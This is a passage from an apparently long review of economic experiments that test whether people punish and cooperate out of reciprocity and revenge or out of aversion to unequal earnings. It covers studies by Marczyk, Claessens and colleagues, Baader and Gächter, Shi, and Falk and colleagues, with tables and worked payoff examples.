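American victims rarely punished a partner who had taken nothing, so the 11% was a response to theft. Indian victims punished innocent partners about as often as they punished thieves who had not overtaken them. They punished more often only when the thief ended up with more than they had, as Raihani and McAuliffe had reported for all victims. Bone and colleagues went back to the 2012 data and found 130 victims in India and 97 in the United States, with the same difference between the groups. There, 16% of Indian victims and 3% of American victims had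 punished a partner who took nothing, and combining the two groups had hidden the Americans' response to theft.

Bone and colleagues suggest that people punish more indiscriminately where civic norms are weaker and resources scarcer, because harming others there is a way to compete for status. The study compared only two countries, each represented by volunteers from an online marketplace, so many other differences could be responsible. The comparison does show that people may differ in whether they punish harm or gaps. In both countries, though, falling behind in earnings more than doubled the rate at which victims punished thieves.

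### A gap without a theft

Marczyk pointed out that in all of these experiments, victims fell behind only when someone had taken money from them, so nobody could punish the gap without also punishing the theft. Marczyk's own experiment separated the two with 309 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Each started with 100 points, worth 25 cents, and learned that a second player had done one of three things: taken 20 of the participant's points, destroyed 20 of them without gaining anything, or added 20 to their own score at no cost to anyone. The participant could then remove 30 points from the other player for free.

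| What the other player did | Participant still ahead | Participant level | Participant behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took 20 points | 39% | 47% | 75% |
| Destroyed 20 points | 53% | 51% | 63% |
| Gained 20 points harmlessly | 19% | 14% | 18% |

The bottom row is evidence against inequity aversion. A participant with 100 points who saw the other player move up to 120 could have reduced them to 90 without giving up any points. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, anyone who minds being behind at all would have done so, because the model assumes that being ahead never bothers people more than being behind by the same amount (β ≤ α), so being 10 ahead must bother them less than being 20 behind. Only 18% did it, about the same as when the participant was not behind. Some of the rest may have disliked the gap but disliked hurting an innocent person more, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula has no term for that.

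Harm seems to be a sufficient reason to punish, and a gap in earnings seems to make the harm count for more. The top row shows that being behind matters a good deal after a theft. This does not fit a simple sum of the two motives, in which a gap should add about as much to punishment with or without a theft. It does not fit Falk and Fischbacher's model either, which multiplies the motives, because victims who are level have no grievance in that model, and about half of them punished here.

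Each cell has only about 34 people, so the rise from 51% to 63% among those whose points the other player destroyed could be chance or a real effect of the gap. The gap was also 40 points after taking but only 20 points, worth 5 cents, after destruction or a harmless gain, which gave an inequity-averse person less to object to. The other player did not exist. Marczyk needed this deception to get enough cases of pure destruction, which real players seldom choose, but some participants may have seen through it.

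Deutchman (2020), in *The urge to punish is not only about revenge*, describes a larger experiment that did find punishment without theft. In one condition, a player could steal from another. In a second, the player could give the other money at no cost to themselves, and the money disappeared if they didn't. People were more likely to punish a player who withheld the money if this left that player richer than they were. Withholding free money is still unfriendly, so this condition doesn't fully isolate the effect of a gap in earnings. But the act was equally unfriendly whether or not it left a gap, so the extra punishment must have had something to do with who ended up ahead. Deutchman and three colleagues published the full results, from 2,426 participants, in 2021, and the title gives their conclusion: *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion*.

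### Disapproval instead of a fine

Marczyk also asked participants to rate how immoral the other player's behaviour had been, from 0 to 4. The average rating was 1.75 for destruction, 1.15 for taking and 0.30 for a harmless gain. Whether the other player ended up ahead did not significantly affect these ratings, but it had a large effect on how many participants punished a taker. People seem to judge an act by the harm it does, and to pay more attention to relative earnings when deciding whether to fine someone.

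Leibbrandt and López-Pérez (2014), in *Different Carrots and Different Sticks*, tested this split directly on 176 students in Madrid. A first mover chose between two divisions of money in each of four games. For a fee of 50 cents, the second mover could respond to each possible choice. In one group, 46 second movers could add or remove up to €10 from the first mover's earnings. In the other group, 42 second movers could only send a score from −100 to +100, which the instructions described as disapproval or approval. Five of the eight possible choices bring out the difference (10 points were worth €1):

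| First mover chose (first mover / second mover) | First mover turned down | Second movers who fined | Second movers who disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 / 100 | 250 / 250 | 56.5% | 52.4% |
| 250 / 100 | 200 / 150 | 45.7% | 38.1% |
| 200 / 150 | 250 / 100 | 37.0% | 14.3% |
| 100 / 200 | 100 / 300 | 28.3% | 35.7% |
| 150 / 150 | 100 / 200 | 15.2% | 2.4% |

In the third row, the first mover gave up 50 points to help the second mover but was still the richer of the two. Few second movers disapproved, but more than a third of those who could impose a fine did so. In the fourth row, the first mover withheld 100 points from the second mover for no gain and was still the poorer of the two. Disapproval was slightly more common than fines in this case, though the difference could be due to chance.

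The strength of the responses follows the same pattern. For every 10 points a second mover trailed by, the amount they gave or took away shifted by about 2 points against the first mover, while 10 points of harm shifted it by about 1.2. For approval and disapproval, the corresponding figures were 0.8 and 2.1. The difference between the effects of trailing and harm is statistically reliable only for disapproval. When Leibbrandt and López-Pérez looked at fines alone, however, trailing predicted the size of the fines but harm did not.

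People who care about the gap in earnings have a reason to fine others rather than rebuke them, because only a fine can change the gap. Fines are therefore a biased measure of motives. Leibbrandt and López-Pérez suspect that most punishment between ordinary people is disapproval. If so, experiments with fines make payoff comparison look more important than it is in daily life. But people also use fines to respond to harm, as the cooperators in Zurich did when they paid for fines that could not change the gap.

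### Sorting people by strategy

All of these studies compare how often groups of people punish under different conditions. We cannot tell from a group average whether everyone has both motives to some degree or whether some people punish harm and others punish gaps. In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) recruited representative samples of 1,014 people in the United Kingdom and 996 in the United States. Each person played six games, and the researchers looked for a pattern in their choices.

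In every game, one player could take £0.20 from another. Participants decided in advance whether to punish that player if the player took the money and whether to do so if the player did not, so each made twelve decisions. Punishing always cost £0.10, and it removed £0.30 from the other player in every game except D.

| Game | Before (participant / other player) | After the taking | Special feature |
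|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0.70 / £0.10 | £0.50 / £0.30 | Participant stays ahead |
| B | £0.70 / £0.30 | £0.50 / £0.50 | Taking makes them equal |
| C | £0.70 / £0.30 | £0.50 / £0.50 | A computer decides whether the other player takes the money |
| D | £0.70 / £0.30 | £0.50 / £0.50 | Punishment removes only £0.10 |
| E | £0.70 / £0.50 | £0.50 / £0.70 | Participant falls behind |
| F | £1.00 / £0.70 | £1.00 / £0.90 | The victim is a third person, who falls from £0.70 to £0.50 |

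Claessens and colleagues wrote down nine strategies before collecting any data, each with its own pattern across the twelve decisions. The last column shows how many people in both countries combined matched each pattern exactly in all twelve decisions.

| Strategy | Punishes | Exact matches (of 2,010) |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | Nobody | 873 (43.4%) |
| Egalitarian | Takers in E and F | 136 (6.8%) |
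| Avoid being behind | Takers in E | 129 (6.4%) |
| Norm-enforcing | Takers in A, B, D, E and F | 24 (1.2%) |
| Deterrent | Takers in A, B, D and E | 15 (0.7%) |
| Revenge | Takers in A to E | 11 (0.5%) |
| Competitive | Everyone, except in D | 4 (0.2%) |
| Get ahead | Takers in B and C | 2 (0.1%) |
| Antisocial | Only those who do not take | 0 |
| No exact match | | 816 (40.6%) |

Of the 321 people who matched a strategy that involves punishing, 265 punished only when it would reduce inequality. Only 50 matched one of the three strategies that respond to harm regardless of earnings. The results were almost the same in the two countries.

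Claessens and colleagues' "revenge" strategy covers people who punish whoever ended up with their money, even if that player had no choice. A person who takes revenge only for deliberate harm would punish takers in A, B, D and E, but not in C, where a computer made the decision. Claessens and colleagues would have counted that person as deterrent. Someone who follows direct reciprocity is therefore more likely to appear in the deterrent row than in the revenge row. The two rows still add up to a small number.

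More seriously, two-fifths of the sample matched none of the nine patterns. Some of these people may have followed a strategy and slipped once or twice. If people make a mistake on 5% of decisions, only 54% of them get through twelve without one. But slips at that rate would also have caused nearly half of those who meant never to punish to do so at least once, and 43% of the whole sample never punished. It is more likely that many of the unmatched people were following rules that were not on the list. Claessens and colleagues report that common ones included punishing only the taker in Game F, punishing everybody, and punishing every taker in all six games. People who followed the last rule clearly responded to harm and not to the gap, but they are not among the 50 because that rule was not one of the nine patterns.

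To include everybody, Claessens and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for mistakes. In the model, each person either follows one of the nine strategies or chooses at random. People who follow a strategy punish with a probability of 0.95 when it calls for punishment and 0.05 when it doesn't. The researchers then estimated the mixture that best reproduces the data. If 80% of people had the strategy of never punishing and 20% were egalitarian, for instance, the predicted rate of punishment for takers in Game E would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 23%. When the researchers estimated the error rate from the data instead of fixing it at 5%, it came out at 3%.

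In this analysis, never punishing was again the most common strategy, followed by the egalitarian strategy, then norm enforcement and getting ahead. The egalitarian strategy's lead is odd, because nearly as many people exactly matched the strategy of avoiding being behind. The form of the model probably explains it. As the paper writes the equation, the model mixes the strategies separately for each decision, so it fits the average punishment rate in each of the twelve decisions, not the combinations that individuals chose. It cannot distinguish a population in which the same people punish in both E and F from one in which some people punish only in E and others only in F.

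Claessens and colleagues reran the model with an added strategy of punishing only in Game F. Support for the egalitarian strategy fell, while support for avoiding being behind and for the new strategy rose, bringing the estimates closer to the exact counts. They left the new strategy out of their later analyses because earlier research had found that people who punish on behalf of others usually also punish on their own behalf. They note that Game F had the largest gap, £0.40 between the taker and the victim, so people who punished only there may have been responding to the unfairness to a third person or to the size of the gap. The estimate of how many people are egalitarian therefore depends on whether the model includes the new strategy, which the data do not settle, but the finding that few people match a pure revenge pattern holds either way.

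Only 62% of participants believed that their decisions had real consequences for anyone else, which also casts doubt on the results. Claessens and colleagues answer that people tend to behave in much the same way in hypothetical games, but similar average behavior is less reassuring for a study that sorts people by their exact decisions. The cost of punishing may also have affected which strategies people followed. Avoiding being behind required only one punishment, while deterrence required four and the competitive strategy ten. Claessens and colleagues paid each participant for one randomly chosen game, so nobody had to bear the cost of all their punishments, and they point out that some cheap strategies were rare too. But 72% of those who never punished said that they would have reduced someone's bonus if it had been free.

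People who gave more weight to other people's earnings in a separate test were more likely to follow an egalitarian strategy or never to punish. In the United States, people with more authoritarian views were more likely to punish to avoid earning less than others or to earn more than them. When asked about their reasons afterwards, egalitarians and norm-enforcers tended to describe their strategies correctly, but people who followed the deterrent strategy did not.

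### Why the results differ

Raihani and Bshary, reviewing this work in 2019, judged that punishers were at least as sensitive to inequity as to losses, while Marczyk and Deutchman's group give more weight to losses. The price of punishment accounts for some of the disagreement. These are the rates at which victims punished a thief in the taking games, from the cheapest punishment to the most expensive:

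| Experiment | Price of punishment | Victim level or ahead | Victim behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marczyk | Free | 39–47% | 75% |
| Bone and Raihani | 5 cents removes 15 | 19% | 34% |
| Bone and colleagues, US victims | 10 cents removes 30 | 11% | 27% |
| Bone and Raihani | 5 cents removes 5 | 6% | 10% |

When punishment costs more, fewer victims punish, whether or not they are behind, but those who are behind still punish at roughly twice the rate of the others. An experimenter who makes punishment expensive will therefore find few people who punish harm on its own, and may find none if the sample is small. Raihani and McAuliffe had 280 victims in six conditions, or about 47 per condition. The 97 Americans among them, who might have shown the effect of theft, averaged about 16 per condition.

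How people are counted matters even more. The illustration in the last section also applies to Game E, where punishing costs 10, removes 30 from the taker and closes a gap of 20. For a victim who puts a weight of 0.2 on each unit of being behind and 0.25 on each unit removed from someone who meant harm, punishing in Game E is worth 20 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.25 = 11.5, which is more than the fee of 10. Punishing is worth at most 7.5 in Games A and B, where there is no gap to close, and at most 2.5 in Game D. In Game C nobody meant any harm, and in Game F nobody harmed the participant. So this victim punishes only in Game E, and Claessens and colleagues would classify them as someone who avoids being behind, even though the wish for revenge supplied 7.5 of the 11.5.

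Group averages would suggest two motives. Among similar people who put somewhat different weights on revenge and the earnings gap, a few would care enough about revenge to punish without a gap, and more would punish with one. The averages and the strategy count would both be accurate. The count shows when a person will pay to punish, and someone who is mostly angry about the theft may do so only when there is a gap.

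A person who cared only about the gap would also punish only in Game E, provided that their weight on being behind was above 0.5. To tell this person apart from the first victim, an experimenter would need a version of Game E in which a computer took the money. The first victim would then have a reason worth only 4 and would not punish, while the person who cared only about the gap would still pay to do so. Claessens and colleagues used the computer only when the taking left both players with £0.50, so their data cannot show how many of the 129 people who avoided being behind would have punished a partner who was not to blame as readily as one who had taken the money.

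## Is matching another's cooperation a form of reciprocity or of payoff comparison?

People who cooperate only when their partner does may be returning a favour, or they may care only about how the money is divided, because copying the partner also keeps earnings equal in most social dilemmas. When experimenters keep the money the same and change only what the partner did, cooperation rises by about 10 percentage points. Most second movers who cooperate would apparently have chosen the same division even if the partner had done nothing.

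### A choice that separates the two motives

Suppose that in a sequential prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 60 if both cooperate and 40 if both defect, while a lone cooperator earns 20 and the other player earns 100. If the first mover cooperates, the second mover can cooperate for 60 each, or defect and finish 80 ahead. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a second mover whose aversion to being ahead, β, is above 0.5 cooperates, because 100 − 80β is then less than 60. If the first mover defects, the second mover can defect for 40 each, or cooperate and finish with 20, which is 80 behind. The second mover defects whatever their aversion to being behind, α. An inequity-averse second mover with a high enough β therefore copies the first mover in both cases because of the payoffs alone. A reciprocator also copies, but does so to repay cooperation or to withhold it from someone who gave none.

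In a modified version of the game, a second mover whose partner has cooperated can cooperate, which leaves the second mover with 60 and the partner with 100, or defect, which leaves them with 80 each.

| Second mover's situation | Cooperate (own / partner's earnings) | Defect (own / partner's earnings) | Inequity-averse person (β above 0.5) | Reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner defected | 20 / 100 | 40 / 40 | Defects | Defects |
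| Partner cooperated | 60 / 60 | 100 / 20 | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Partner cooperated, new payoffs | 60 / 100 | 80 / 80 | Defects | Cooperates |

A second mover who returns cooperation gives up 40 so that the partner gains 40 under the original payoffs, and gives up 20 so that the partner gains 20 under the new ones. Anyone grateful enough to give up one unit for each unit the partner gains in the original game should do so in the new one. The second mover's cooperation doesn't change the pair's total earnings in either game, so a wish to increase the total cannot explain it.

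In the new game, however, a first mover who cooperates earns at least 80, compared with 40 from mutual defection, so even a selfish first mover would cooperate and may not deserve thanks. An experimenter could fix this by letting the first mover secure 90 by defecting, which would leave the second mover with 40. A first mover who cooperated would then earn 10 less unless the second mover reciprocated.

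### Making cooperation more expensive

Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022), in *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, tested how far the payoffs alone determine who cooperates. In their first study, 106 workers on Mechanical Turk and 143 students at the University of Nottingham played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas, with no feedback between games. Participants decided in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection. Mutual cooperation always paid each player 500 points, and the other payoffs varied. For each game, the table gives the share of people who were conditional cooperators and the β above which Fehr and Schmidt's model predicts conditional cooperation.

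| Second mover defects after cooperation (second / first mover) | Both defect (each) | β needed | Mechanical Turk | Nottingham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 20 | 200 | 0.17 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 600 / 40 | 400 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 600 / 90 | 200 | 0.20 | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| 600 / 180 | 400 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 800 / 20 | 200 | 0.38 | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| 800 / 40 | 400 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
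| 800 / 90 | 200 | 0.42 | 33.0% | 28.0% |
| 800 / 180 | 400 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

Conditional cooperation becomes less common as the β it requires rises, though not smoothly. More than 70% of people in each sample changed strategy at least once, and only 13% of the Mechanical Turk workers and 10% of the students were conditional cooperators in all eight games. Few people return cooperation regardless of what it costs them. In the journal version of the paper, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) conclude that conditional cooperation depends on incentives and social preferences and is not a fixed trait.

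This pattern fits both payoff comparison and reciprocity by someone who also cares about their own earnings. Someone who wants to repay a favour will do so less often when defecting pays 800 than when it pays 600, and more often when defecting would leave the partner with almost nothing. Varying the payoff from mutual defection is a better test. Once the first mover has cooperated, nobody can receive that payoff, so a person who compares earnings should ignore it. A reciprocator should take it into account, because it determines how much the first mover's cooperation helped. Cooperation that raises the second mover's prospects from 200 to 500 is a bigger favour than cooperation that raises them from 400 to 500.

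The top two rows of the table differ almost only in that payoff. Conditional cooperation was slightly more common where the favour was smaller, the opposite of what a reciprocator would do. In the similar pair of games where defecting paid 800, the difference went in opposite directions in the two samples.

Baader and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in a second study, with 97 second movers at Nottingham. Each played 64 games and decided only how to respond to cooperation. From these choices, they estimated the weight that each second mover put on the first mover's earnings, while allowing for random errors. Among the 70 people with usable estimates, the weight averaged 0.41 and was reliably above zero for 64. A model of selfish choices with errors predicted 80% of these people's decisions correctly, and adding the weight raised this to 89%. When they let the weight vary with the payoff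 from mutual defection, it varied significantly for only 4 of 68 second movers. At the 10% significance level they used, chance alone would produce about seven.

This is evidence against one form of reciprocity, in which gratitude grows with the size of the favour, but it does not rule out a constant response to cooperation. Every choice followed a cooperative first move, so if people treat a cooperator better than a stranger, that extra goodwill would be part of the 0.41. Baader and colleagues note that earlier researchers found average values of 0.47 and 0.48 for β in modified dictator games, where the other person has done nothing. The similarity suggests that the extra goodwill is small, although the samples and methods differ. The weight may not reflect a dislike of inequality either. Second movers in these games always earned at least as much as first movers, so it could equally reflect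 ordinary generosity towards someone who has less.

### The same money after different actions

In Shi's *Essays on Conditional Cooperation* (2025), 152 students at the University of Essex first made 14 dictator choices between two divisions of money. They then played 16 sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the first mover's choice to cooperate or defect gave the second mover the same pairs of divisions to choose from. A person who cares only about final earnings should choose the same division both times.

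Students were about 10 percentage points more likely to choose the cooperative division after a first mover had cooperated than when they were dictators. After a first mover had defected, their choices were similar to those they had made as dictators. Across the games that Shi reports in detail, 26% to 53% of second movers returned cooperation, so the first mover's action accounts for less than half of their cooperation. However, all the students made the dictator choices first, so practice or boredom could have affected the difference.

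Shi also found an explanation for why the payoff from mutual defection seemed not to matter at Nottingham. This payoff was the same for both players in the Nottingham games, so raising it made the first mover's cooperation less valuable to the second mover but also meant the first mover gave up more by cooperating. Shi varied the two players' payoffs separately. In the four games below, a second mover whose partner had cooperated always chose between 600 tokens each and 1,000 for themselves with 180 for the partner.

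| First mover's payoff if both had defected | Second mover's payoff if both had defected | Second movers who returned cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 36.8% |
| 200 | 580 | 25.7% |
| 580 | 200 | 46.1% |
| 580 | 580 | 29.6% |

Second movers returned cooperation less often when they would have received 580 anyway than when they would have received only 200, and the difference is highly reliable. When they would otherwise have received 200, they returned cooperation more often if the first mover had given up a safe 580, with the rate rising from 36.8% to 46.1%. When they would have received 580 anyway, the rise was under 4 points and could be chance. Raising both payoffs together reduced the rate by only about 7 points because the two effects partly cancelled out.

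Models in which only final earnings matter cannot explain these differences. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model correctly predicts that second movers will be less grateful when they would have done well anyway, but it does not account for what the first mover gave up. The students saw many games that differed in a single number, which may have drawn their attention to payoffs they would otherwise have overlooked. They did not expect others to react this way. On average, they put the chance that a second mover would return cooperation at about 46%, both when the second mover's payoff from mutual defection was 200 and when it was 580. They earned nothing for these guesses, so they may not have thought hard about them.

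Second movers also responded to the payoffs they could still receive, and here the students did compare earnings. Raising the first mover's reward for mutual cooperation from 600 to 850 increased cooperation from 44.7% to 52.0% when the second mover also earned 850. When the second mover earned only 600, the same raise lowered cooperation from 36.8% to 30.9%. Neither change is reliable on its own, but their directions fit a dislike of falling behind. Still, nearly a third of second movers chose to end up 250 tokens behind their partner when they could have been 820 ahead. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, only someone with a β above 0.70 would make that choice, since α must be at least as large as β. Some of these people were probably repaying the first mover or being generous.

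### When equal contributions bring equal earnings

Reciprocity and payoff comparison are harder to tell apart in public goods games, because equal contributions usually mean equal earnings. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) put students at the University of Arizona in groups of five for ten rounds. Each student had 50 tokens per round, and every token in the common pot paid a third of a token to each member. During each 90-second round, players could raise their contributions one token at a time while watching information about the others. In some groups, they could also lower their contributions.

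In the second of two experiments, with 100 students, players saw only the lowest contribution in their group or only the highest. The others gave about one more token for each extra token from the lowest contributor, but only about half a token more for each extra token from the highest. Players seemed mainly to want to avoid giving more than the least generous member. When they could see the lowest contribution and nobody could withdraw tokens, three of the five groups reached contribution rates of 60% to 100% in the later rounds. Players in these groups kept their contributions about one token above the minimum, and each small increase encouraged the others to follow. In the other two groups, contributions fell below 10%.

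Kurzban and colleagues take the results as evidence of both inequity aversion and reciprocity, but the game cannot separate the two. Everyone receives the same amount from the pot, so a player who gives 10 tokens more than another earns exactly 10 less. Matching the lowest contribution therefore also keeps a player from falling behind the highest earner. The groups also stayed together for all ten rounds, so a selfish player could gain by raising the minimum and getting the others to follow.

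When group members start with unequal sums, equal contributions don't produce equal earnings. If one member starts with 80 tokens and another with 50, equal contributions leave the richer one 30 ahead. Rodriguez-Lara (2018), in *No evidence of inequality aversion in the investment game*, studied repayment in a trust game with unequal starting sums at the University of Valencia. Forty-eight trustors and 48 trustees began each of four rounds with 10 or 40 tokens and a new partner. Suppose a trustor sends 10, so that the trustee receives 30. The table compares the share of that 30 that would make earnings as equal as possible with the average share that trustees returned across all the amounts they received.

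| Trustor's / trustee's starting tokens | Share that would best equalise earnings | Average share returned |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 10 | 17% | 22% |
| 10 / 10 | 67% | 29% |
| 40 / 40 | 67% | 24% |
| 10 / 40 | 100% | 22% |

Trustees returned about the same share whoever was richer. This is strong evidence that few of them were trying to equalise earnings, although each average comes from only 22 to 31 people. It is weaker evidence of reciprocity, because the average returns were below a third, the share that would have given trustors back what they had sent. This was largely because between 28% and 42% of trustees returned nothing. The experiment also had no comparison in which trustees received the money by chance. Rodriguez-Lara mentions an earlier experiment with different people in each condition, in which trustees tended not to repay if repaying would increase inequality. It therefore remains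 unclear whether trustees in trust games are reciprocating or comparing payoffs.

Suarez and colleagues came closer to testing the choice in which the two motives conflict. In each of 16 trials, 40 students in São Paulo could let their partner earn 100 points while they earned 20, or keep both at 20. A person who dislikes being behind should always refuse the partner the extra points. The students were substantially more generous after the partner had helped them earn 100 points than after it had refused. The partner was the computer program described earlier, and the students gave up no points by helping it, so the study shows that goodwill can overcome a dislike of being behind when helping requires no sacrifice of one's own points. Habit may also have contributed, because students had earned 100 points by choosing a blue card when the partner was helpful, and the blue card was also the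 generous choice in the test that followed.

### Planning a response and choosing blind

Most of these experiments ask second movers to plan a response to each possible action, a procedure called the strategy method. It gives researchers a complete set of responses from everyone, but it may change how people think about the game. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, tested this with 1,088 people in Germany. Each person had €10 and could transfer any part of it to a partner, who received double the amount sent. They guessed how much their partner would transfer, chose their own transfer without knowing the partner's choice, and then planned a transfer for every whole-euro amount the partner might send.

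People transferred €5.94 on average when they chose without knowing the partner's transfer, compared with €4.72 if they had followed their own plans for the amount they expected the partner to send. The two averages would be equal if the method made no difference. Free riders gave nothing or almost nothing under both methods. Among conditional cooperators, the gap came from those who expected the partner to send between €2 and €5. Those who expected more chose nearly the same amount under both methods.

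Columbus and Böhm suspected that the two methods bring different social norms to mind. To test this, they asked 222 other people to rate how appropriate each transfer was, and paid them for giving the most common answer. The main analysis covers 148 people who expected transfers of half or less. Raters considered it most appropriate to give half when both players chose at the same time, and to match the partner's transfer under the strategy method, where the rated player was responding to a particular transfer. On a scale from −1 to 1, giving exactly half raised the rating by 0.36 under simultaneous choice but lowered it by 0.72 under the strategy method. Matching the partner raised it by 0.83 under the strategy method and had no reliable effect under simultaneous choice.

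Fairness in this study is different from payoff comparison. Someone who gives €5 to a partner who sends €2 ends with €9, while the partner ends with €18. To keep earnings equal, a player has to match the partner's transfer, as a reciprocator does. The study therefore shows that planning responses encourages matching, but not whether people match to repay the partner or to avoid falling behind. Everyone in the first experiment also chose a transfer without knowing the partner's, and only then made a plan, so the order could explain some of the drop in transfers.

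The method complicates Shi's comparison, because students planned responses in the sequential games but made single choices as dictators. Seeing the responses to cooperation and defection side by side may have made matching seem more appropriate. The German results suggest that this did not matter much, since the two methods gave nearly the same results when people expected a generous partner, and Shi's 10-point difference comes from responses to full cooperation. But an experiment in which second movers made a single choice after learning the first mover's choice would be a cleaner test.

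### Seeing earnings instead of actions

The information that players see about each other could also favour one motive. In *Relative Gain Maximization in Experimental Games* (1967), an early experiment on two-person games, David Messick and Warren Thorngate found that players who could see the other person's payoffs as well as their own were more inclined to choose whatever put them further ahead, which is competitive payoff comparison. Players who saw only their own payoffs could not compete over the difference and paid more attention to how much they earned.

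In a group, the same information can have different effects depending on how experimenters present it. Suppose that in one of Kurzban and colleagues' groups, four members contribute all 50 of their tokens and the fifth contributes nothing. A list of contributions shows four players at 50 and one at 0. A list of earnings shows four players at about 67 and one at about 117. Anyone who knows the rules can work out one list from the other, but the free rider is at the bottom of the first and the top of the second. A player who copies whoever has the highest number would contribute after seeing the first list and free ride after seeing the second.

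In *Feedback, Punishment and Cooperation in Public Good Experiments* (2010), Nikos Nikiforakis compared groups that saw each other's contributions with groups that saw each other's earnings. Players could pay to punish one another, and the kind of feedback did not change anyone's incentives. The groups that saw earnings contributed significantly less and also earned less. Nikiforakis favoured the explanation that the feedback affected what standard of contribution each group settled on, though rivalry is another possible reason. A list of contributions shows what the others are giving and who has fallen short, whereas players have to work that out from a list of earnings.

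In the sequential games of Baader and colleagues and of Shi, second movers saw both players' earnings for every possible choice, so people who think in terms of earnings had all the information they needed. If second movers knew only that their partner had cooperated, and not what the partner would earn, they could still return the favour but could not compare payoffs precisely. Such games might show more reciprocity than the 10 points that Shi found.

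## Does it matter whether the other person meant it?

People who can see what someone chose respond to the choice as well as to the money. Second movers punish a loss far more heavily when a person chose it than when a dice roll caused it, and they reject an unfair offer more often if the proposer could have made a fair one. Some also respond to gaps in earnings that nobody caused. Researchers disagree about which response is larger when luck can also affect the result of a choice. Part of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how much the choice affected the second mover's earnings compared with luck.

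### A person or a pair of dice

Someone who only compares payoffs should respond to a division of money the same way whether a person chose it or dice decided it. This is why Claessens and colleagues let a computer decide in one of their six games.

Blount (1995) found that responders in the ultimatum game accepted much lower offers from a random device than from a proposer who stood to gain. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008) doubted that this comparison was sound in *Testing theories of fairness*. Responders to human offers had to make an offer themselves before learning which role they would play, which may have changed how they saw the game. In one condition, the experimenters made the offers and let responders believe that proposers had.

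Falk and colleagues ran their own test with the moonlighting game and 112 students in Zurich. Each player started with 12 points, worth one Swiss franc each. The first mover could take or give up to 6 points, and the experimenters tripled any gift. Each point the second mover spent on punishment took 3 points from the first mover. For 33 second movers, the first mover chose the move. For the other 23, an experimenter determined it by rolling two dice at the second mover's desk. Every second mover planned a response to each of the 13 possible moves. The table shows how much they changed the first mover's points, on average, for five of those moves.

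| First move | Points afterwards (first / second mover) | Response when the first mover chose | Response when dice chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes 6 | 18 / 6 | −8.1 | −1.4 |
| Takes 2 | 14 / 10 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Does nothing | 12 / 12 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Gives 2 | 10 / 18 | +1.7 | −0.4 |
| Gives 6 | 6 / 30 | +6.6 | +1.4 |

Second movers responded to the largest moves about a fifth as strongly when dice chose the move as when a person did. When a dice roll took 6 points from the second mover, the median response was to do nothing, even though the first mover now had three times as much money. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, anyone with an α above 0.5 would have punished. For each extra point given or taken, responses rose by about 0.3 points when dice chose, which is only weakly significant, and by 1.2 points when a person chose. Of the second movers who faced dice, 30% never rewarded or punished,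 while everyone who faced a person did so for at least one move.

Second movers might have resented the dice if the dice had been more likely than people to take money. To prevent this, Falk and colleagues matched the odds to what people had done in an earlier experiment, in which 24% gave all 6 points and 7% took 6, and told both groups the odds.

Rolling dice removes the first mover's control as well as their intention. Charness and Levine (2004), in *The Road to Hell*, point to evidence that people may be more generous to someone who had no say in what happened. If so, second movers may have spared the first mover partly out of sympathy, and the dice results understate how much they minded the payoff gap. Planning responses in advance might also have exaggerated the difference between reactions to choices and to dice rolls. A referee suggested to Falk and colleagues that people may get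 angry just imagining an unfair choice, but might get angry about a bad roll only once it has happened.

Falk and colleagues found that intent mattered about as much for kind acts as for harmful ones. Offerman (1999), in *Hurting hurts more than Helping helps*, instead reports that people were 67% more likely to respond in kind to a harmful act if it was intentional, but only 25% more likely to do so for a helpful act. Offerman had predicted this difference from the self-serving bias, the tendency to credit ourselves when things go well and blame others when they go badly. Several other experimenters found little or no sign that intentions affect how people respond to kindness. Falk and colleagues suggest that this was because first movers in most of those experiments could only be more or less generous and could not hurt anybody, so a kind choice did not stand out. In some of the experiments,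 returning a favour also greatly increased the pair's total earnings, so people who like a larger total would have returned it whether or not anyone had been kind.

### What else the person could have done

Experimenters can also have a person make the offer and vary the alternatives available to them. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) did this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* with four small ultimatum games. In each game, the proposer could keep 8 points and offer 2. When the alternative was a 5/5 split, 44% of responders rejected the offer of 2, compared with only 9% when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10.

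The gap was the same in both games, so by itself it could explain about 9 of the 44 percentage points. It could explain somewhat more if some responders disliked the gap but accepted because 2 was the kindest offer available. In the later Hamburg version, where rejecting an offer cost almost nothing, Hinz and Nicklisch found a smaller difference, 57% with an alternative of 5 versus 32% with an alternative of 1.

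Drouvelis, Hanaki and Shimodaira (2024), in *Deterring Exploitation*, varied the alternatives in a game about taking. A proposer and a responder at the University of Osaka each had 1,000 yen. The proposer could take any share of the responder's money, and the responder could then destroy any share of their own 1,000 yen before the proposer collected. Suppose the proposer takes 60%. If the responder does nothing, the proposer ends with 1,600 yen and the responder with 400. If the responder destroys everything, the proposer ends with 1,000 yen and the responder with nothing. This costs the responder 400 yen and the proposer 600, so the gap narrows from 1,200 yen to 1,000. If the proposer takes less than half, destroying money widens the gap, so an inequity-averse responder should not do it.

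In one version, proposers could only take. In another, they could instead give the responder some of their own money, but none did. Proposers took 54% on average in the first version and 61% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. But 15 of 40 responders destroyed some of their own money when the proposer could have given them money, compared with 6 of 43 when the proposer could only take.

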